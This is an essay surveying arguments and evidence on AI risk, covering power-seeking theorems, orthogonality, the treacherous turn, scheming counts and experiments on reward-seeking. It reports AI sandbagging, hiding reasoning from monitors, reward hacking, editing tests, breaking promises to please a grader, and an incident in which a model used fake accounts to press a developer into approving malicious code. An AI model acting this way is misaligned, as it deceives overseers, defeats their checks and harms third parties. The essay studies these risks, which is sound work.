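In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a countermodel to show how little we can learn about real agents from the counting. He replaces the state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three outside it, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 97% of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there and stay.

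If this prediction is right, engineers can easily make a dangerous agent harmless. If it is wrong, the likely reason is that an intelligent agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and so would value all 97 states about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that agents will avoid being switched off relied on that number.

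The theorem holds in Dreamland, but Dreamland refutes the step from "most arrangements of the rewards" to "most agents that people would build". Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values helping her most. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those values, 18 make some crime the best choice. It does not follow that this person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing does not shuffle values at random. AI training doesn't either, though it may go wrong in other ways.

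Thorstad also argues that the theorems address the wrong conclusion. An agent can prefer to keep its options open without being willing to disempower humanity to do so. Most people would like more money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it.

### Random desires and incomplete rankings of power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow drops the Markov model and asks what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, protect the agent's present desires and leave more choices for later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself, two goals that Nick Bostrom expected most intelligent agents to share. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow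 concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) recovers more of the original idea. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts the argument that optimisation would produce such agents. The agents' utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more options. If the extra options extend the agent's control in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position.

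However, most real choices close off some options and open others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will do. The proof uses two positions, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get.

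| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't tell which position random agents are likelier to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. This refutes the claim that a general measure of power could always predict their choices.

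Tarsney allows an important exception. An agent with nearly absolute power could bring about almost any outcome, so almost any maximiser would find such power attractive unless it was already doing well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The theorems are therefore more informative about a superhuman AI with a real chance of taking over than about one of many AIs that limit one another's power.

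Even absolute power need not harm anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete control over the order. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and will not give way, and the theorems don't establish how often AI systems and people will be in that position.

So power-seeking is still a tendency under certain conditions. That is enough to worry about, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming, as Tarsney notes. But estimating that chance requires evidence about how developers train AI and what it can do.

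### The proof that learning from data is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make the much more reassuring argument that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is *intractable*. This means that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. Landgrebe and Smith also claim that engineers cannot build general AI, but van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof.

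The theorem concerns an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that responds to situations as a person might, at a rate only slightly better than chance. The proof shows that anyone who could always do this quickly could also quickly distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than chance. Under a standard assumption in computer science, nobody can quickly make that distinction, so nobody can always do the engineer's job quickly either.

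In a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples in the data could follow almost any pattern, whereas human behaviour follows particular patterns. He adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for how each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

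The claim that learning behaviour from data must be intractable has a countermodel. If people answered "yes" or "no" to every situation according to just one of 20 features, there would be over a million possible combinations of features, but a learner restricted to rules of this kind would usually find the right one after about ten random examples. Some other short rules are very hard to learn from examples. With the key to a good cipher, a short program can encrypt any message, but nobody can work out the key from the messages. To rule out human-like AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is more like the cipher.

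The proof would also apply to tasks that machines have already learned. Machines learned to tell cats from dogs years ago, but if the data could follow any pattern, replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels on photographs of cats and dogs" would prove that no machine can learn to do so.

Still, on the same standard assumption, no fast method can learn every short rule. Some parts of human thought may also be very hard to learn, and the toy rule with 20 features is not evidence against that. Engineers can find out which parts by trying. Systems that learned largely from data now write programs and prove theorems, which is strong evidence that at least those abilities are within reach.

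### Landry's claim that safe general AI is impossible

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, claims that no artificial general intelligence (AGI) could stay safe for people in the long run. Remmelt Ellen, who has presented the argument to AI safety researchers, calls it *substrate-needs convergence*. The argument does not depend on an AI wanting power or anything else.

The argument starts from the different conditions machines and people need. Factories make computer chips at extremely high temperatures and with toxic chemicals, and many machines last longer without oxygen or water. If machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without human help, their parts and software will vary, and any variant whose effects help it last or spread will become more common. Over time, this will favour machines that change their surroundings to suit machines. Ellen argues that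 no built-in control could detect and correct all these effects, so the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable for people.

One critic suggested that the machines might move elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen replied that a population does not decide things as one, and that the machines that stayed behind would be enough to destroy us. The critic also pointed to India, where people have refrained from eating cows for many generations although they easily could. Ellen answered that AGI would differ from people in ways that matter to the argument, so a human example proves nothing about it. Ellen's caution about the analogy is fair, but anyone who claims that lasting restraint is impossible has to rule out every consistent case of it, so the critic only has to describe one.

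Simple arithmetic provides a counterexample. Suppose the number of copies of a harmful machine variant grows by 10% each year, but inspectors then destroy 20% of them. The number changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, each year, so only about 8% of the original number remain after 20 years. If inspectors destroy only 5% each year, the number more than doubles in the same time. Selection favours the variant in both cases, so selection alone does not determine whether it takes over.

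Ellen could reply that the inspectors are machines too and will eventually fail. If the chance of failure stayed at 0.1% per century forever, failure would become almost certain. But if the chance halved every century, the total could never exceed 0.2%. To show that safety is impossible, Landry would need to show that the risk cannot keep falling in this way. He could exclude these countermodels by assuming that no control system can keep up with selection, but that assumption is most of what he set out to prove, and it would need evidence from engineering and biology.

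The critic thought the argument could at best show that safe AGI is practically impossible, not logically impossible. Ellen answered, correctly, that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. A government does not need a theorem to regulate a dangerous technology. Selection among self-reproducing machines could be a serious danger, and the inspector example gives no reason to think that real inspectors would catch 20% rather than 5%.

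### Matching the countermodel to the claim

These cases support the rule that a single countermodel refutes a claim only if the claim allows no exceptions. One capable agent that chooses between an egg and an album without maximising expected utility is enough to refute "every capable agent must maximise expected utility". A critic of "most agents will seek power" has to show that exceptions are common among the agents people are likely to build. A credence of 0.6 already allows for exceptions, so a critic has to give a reason to think them more likely than the forecaster did.

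## From "could be" to "probably" in arguments that AI is dangerous

People who think AI is dangerous use countermodels too. Their best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, even if it has to use people as raw material. The example answers the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have good goals. That claim allows no exceptions, so one possible exception is enough to refute it, even though nobody expects a company to build such a machine on purpose.

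### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general point in 2012 as the *orthogonality thesis*. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) quotes the thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding the means to an end.

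Stuart Armstrong's 2013 article, *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version that covers only high intelligence. One of his examples is AIXI, an ideal agent that makes predictions with Solomonoff's method and does whatever it expects to earn the most reward. A designer could reward it for paperclips, poems or almost anything else. But AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. By itself, it establishes only a mathematical possibility. Armstrong therefore also argued that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can give it a very wide range of goals. Supporting this engineering claim takes more than a consistency proof.

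The thesis refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it leaves open how likely bad goals are. Anyone who was certain that a superintelligence would be kind because it would be wise has to give up that certainty. But the thesis gives no reason to change a 0.7 probability of kindness if that estimate rests on developers probably choosing sensible goals and checking their work. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) argues that AI trained in the usual way does threaten humanity, but grants that being able to build something is no reason to expect that we will.

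In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) applies the same standard to a different premise, that AI will improve itself explosively. He argues that people who expect this need strong evidence, and that showing it is physically possible, or not ruled out, is not enough.

Some objections to the orthogonality thesis are about probability rather than possibility. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Bostrom with the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the ability to reason might bring moral insight. Bostrom is closer to David Hume, who thought reason is compatible with any final end. If Parfit and Singer are right about most intelligent agents, a forecaster should be more optimistic about AI, but the thesis would still be true because it requires only that exceptions are possible.

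*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because intelligence evolved to serve organisms' needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may be a good reason to doubt that AI would pursue something as pointless as paperclips. However, it does not show that an AI's values would suit us, because intelligence that serves one organism's needs can harm another, as when a cat hunts mice.

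A superintelligence might also reconsider its final goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, notes that people seem more prone to do this than other animals, but calls it a wild extrapolation to conclude that a superintelligence would be even more so. It would also have to judge any new goal by some standard. A paperclip maximiser that used its present goal as the standard would see that giving up that goal leads to fewer paperclips.

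This reasoning has exceptions. Suppose other agents can read an AI's goals and will destroy any AI that cares only about paperclips. Such an AI might then make more paperclips by changing its goal to one the other agents accept. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* uses cases that depend on the environment to refute a strong version of the thesis, which says that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. These cases do not refute the weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in *some* environment.

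### The treacherous turn and sceptical theism

If the thesis leaves an AI's goals open, developers could test them by keeping a new AI in a closed simulation, or "box", and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom answered that an AI with unfriendly goals might see that it can best achieve them by behaving well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. He called the moment when it stops pretending the *treacherous turn*.

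Such an AI could also deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it has become. It might even let its developers switch it off, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. If they monitored its reasoning, it could change how it reasoned. Unlike the hypercomputing-humans model, this story requires no exotic powers, since people hide their intentions all the time. But we can't tell from it how likely an AI is to have unfriendly goals, or to hide them successfully.

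*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares Bostrom's reply with a common response to the problem of evil. Sceptical theists say we can't infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Bostrom similarly blocks the inference from "this AI seems safe" to "this AI is safe". In both cases, a believer protects an important claim from contrary evidence by appealing to a being's superior intelligence.

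This protection can make it hard to decide what to do. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If people can never tell whether suffering serves some greater good, the theist seems to have no way to tell whether to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could make it similarly hard to decide what to do about AI. If a machine could hide its intelligence, a machine of the time, such as Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson, might already have been doing so.

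Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd as a general reason for suspicion, because it resembles Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves there will be another. The other is that Bostrom is right, so we should be even more worried than he is and stop all AI research. Danaher does not choose between them, but concludes that people who debate AI risk need to decide how seriously to take a mere possibility.

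Danaher also limits his own criticism. He writes that legitimate concerns about AI risk can easily survive it, and that he aims to strengthen the arguments, not to ridicule them. The treacherous turn casts doubt only on inferences about AI, whereas scepticism about God's reasons could affect almost everything a theist believes. The comparison is also imperfect in a way that favours Bostrom, because everything in a world God made would be some evidence about God's intentions, while a few tests in a box reveal much less about an AI. Danaher is not certain that Bostrom would reject the evidence however much there was, though he gives several reasons for reading him that way.

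A more recent essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, makes a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that AI will kill everyone. It says the argument includes no theory that data could refute. If a prediction of disaster fits good and bad behaviour equally well, neither kind of behaviour can support it.

Good behaviour can still count as evidence, but how much depends on how well a deceptive AI would recognise tests. Suppose an AI with good goals passes every test, while a deceptive one recognises 95% of tests and fails the rest. Each pass multiplies the odds that the AI is good by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If the tests are independent, a hundred passes multiply the odds by about 170. But if the deceptive AI recognises every test, or behaves well whenever it is unsure, a hundred passes leave the odds unchanged.

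The possibility of a treacherous turn makes good behaviour worthless as evidence only if a deceptive AI would never give itself away. Researchers can measure how often models recognise tests. They can also do things to an AI that nobody can do to God, such as copying it, changing its beliefs, examining its internal activity and comparing it with earlier versions less capable of deceit.

### Carlsmith's count

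Some people have tried to get from "could" to "probably" by counting possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this to models that pretend to share their developers' goals during training in order to gain power later. He calls them *schemers*. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. He describes four kinds of model that would do well:

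- a model that wants gold coins, as its developers intended
- a model that wants something else that nearly always comes with gold coins
- a model that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which might want paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, and collects coins so that its developers will trust it and leave its goals alone

Each of the first three kinds needs a fairly specific goal, but almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer if scheming is a good way to get power. So there are "more" schemers that do well in training. In the strict version of the argument, it follows that training will probably produce a schemer.

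Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version, because training does not pick goals at random. Similarly, factories can build cars even though most arrangements of the parts would not make one. He prefers a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He estimates a roughly 25% chance that a model somewhat more capable than humans would scheme if developers trained it with the standard methods of the time, assuming the model pursues goals and understands its own situation.

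### Belrose and Pope's reply

Belrose and Pope (2024) parody this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network can fit its training examples perfectly and still give almost any answers to new questions. Far more sets of answers are wrong than right, so by the same reasoning, networks should memorise their examples and fail on everything else.

One of their cases is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. It did so even though the share of functions that fit those 992 sums and also get most of the others right is too small for standard software to calculate.

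Tom Goldstein and colleagues found bad networks by rewarding networks for failing on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on others. Many were close to the good network that ordinary training found, which was 98.5% accurate on new data. So there can be many countermodels close to the network that training finds, even though training almost never produces them.

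Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give every outcome the same probability when they have no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides the outcomes. Suppose 1,000 goals would earn a model the highest score in training. One is the goal its developers intended, one is a close substitute, one is reward itself, and the other 997 are long-term goals that would make the model a schemer. The table applies the principle to these goals in three ways.

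| What gets an equal share | Number of shares | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Each goal | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Each of Carlsmith's four kinds of model | 4 | 25% |
| Each answer to "Is it a schemer?" | 2 | 50% |

Dividing the long-term goals more finely raises the first figure. If each came in ten varieties, such as staples of ten different colours, the probability of a schemer would be 99.97%, although nothing about the training had changed. Carlsmith did not get his own 25% by counting kinds of model. The zero-one law for graphs avoids this problem because it specifies that a fair coin decides whether each line is drawn, but nobody has a similar rule for goals. The power-seeking theorems, which count ways of shuffling rewards, have the same weakness when people apply them to real training.

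Carlsmith had already raised a version of this objection. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it is unclear whether to divide our credence about where he will eat by restaurant or by cuisine. Carlsmith also shows that training could quickly overcome even a huge count. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals. Then 100 steps would cancel the advantage, and he thinks a very large training run may have more than a million.

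### What should replace equal shares

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting replied that one should count networks rather than goals or functions. A network is a long list of numerical settings, and a simple rule leaves many of them free. Suppose each network has ten binary settings. A simple rule that fixes three of them leaves seven free, so 128 networks follow it, while only four follow a more complex rule that fixes eight. If training picked networks at random, it would find the simple rule 32 times as often as the complex one. This kind of count predicts that networks will learn to add, so the parody does not refute it.

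But the argument then depends on whether scheming is simple. One commenter argued that it is, because a schemer's goal can be almost anything, so training does not have to specify it precisely. Another objected that if simplicity determines the weights, counting adds nothing to the argument. Carlsmith suspects that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do about when to pretend outweighs any advantage in simplicity.

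In another example, a video game agent was trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though countless odd rules would also have fitted the new levels. This is encouraging, but the agent was far too simple to pretend to have the intended goal, so we can learn little from it about a model that understands its training and could get top scores while pursuing a different goal.

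Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is a list of goals to count. They think that networks learn many context-dependent habits, and that "goals" are just a way to summarise the resulting behaviour. This weakens the idea that training puts a random goal into a separate part of the network. But it does not exclude scheming, because habits can add up to a consistent pursuit of something, as they may do in people who scheme.

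Their objection to counting succeeds, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Removing a bad argument for a high probability doesn't justify a very low one. They need evidence about what training favours, and they briefly offer some, such as the claim that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. But models now write out long chains of reasoning before they act, so this point is weaker than it was.

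### Experiments on reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that pursues what its developers want and a model that pursues only a high score behave identically whenever the same behaviour achieves both. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what models believe. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

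Researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained both copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

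| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have kept its promise more often when OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The late version kept it less often, following the grader instead.

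Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training and 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on o3 grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. The balance among the other three changed much less. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the grader's average effect on one point of style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In another, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

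To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It worked well for models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leaders. A model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

This is much better evidence about goals than a count, because the result could have gone the other way. But it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to gain power later. Only the second is a schemer, so the 87% does not estimate the probability of a treacherous turn.

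The researchers used documents partly because some models recognized a simpler test as a test. When the prompt stated what the grader wanted, one model treated this as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leaders. Another said it should side with users because graders would reward that. Both looked well behaved, but the second gave the reason a reward-seeker would give. Højmark and colleagues warn that future models may notice implanted beliefs too.

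Other models also show signs of similar behaviour. According to Anthropic's documentation, a version of Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the answers to a task and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a small real example of the kind of concealment Bostrom described. Researchers looking inside Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. This kind of evidence partly answers Danaher's worry, because it does not depend on what the model reveals in its output.

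### The incident in the UK tests and METR's review

Some evidence comes from accidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

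The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate in this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. This shows that the behaviour was not a freak event, but several explanations fit it. The model may have had a harmful goal of its own, or it may have pursued its assigned goal without giving enough weight to the means.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. This is an instance of Danaher's problem, but it concerns particular models, and further experiments can help settle it.

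Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) weighs such evidence for the company's models as a whole. It concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Its four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training methods Anthropic actually used, and tests of the models themselves. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and they can support a stronger conclusion together only if they would not all fail for the same reason. One possible shared weakness, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

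Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards.

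Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The evidence therefore supports a low estimate of risk for the models of mid-2026, but most of that support will weaken as models become more capable.
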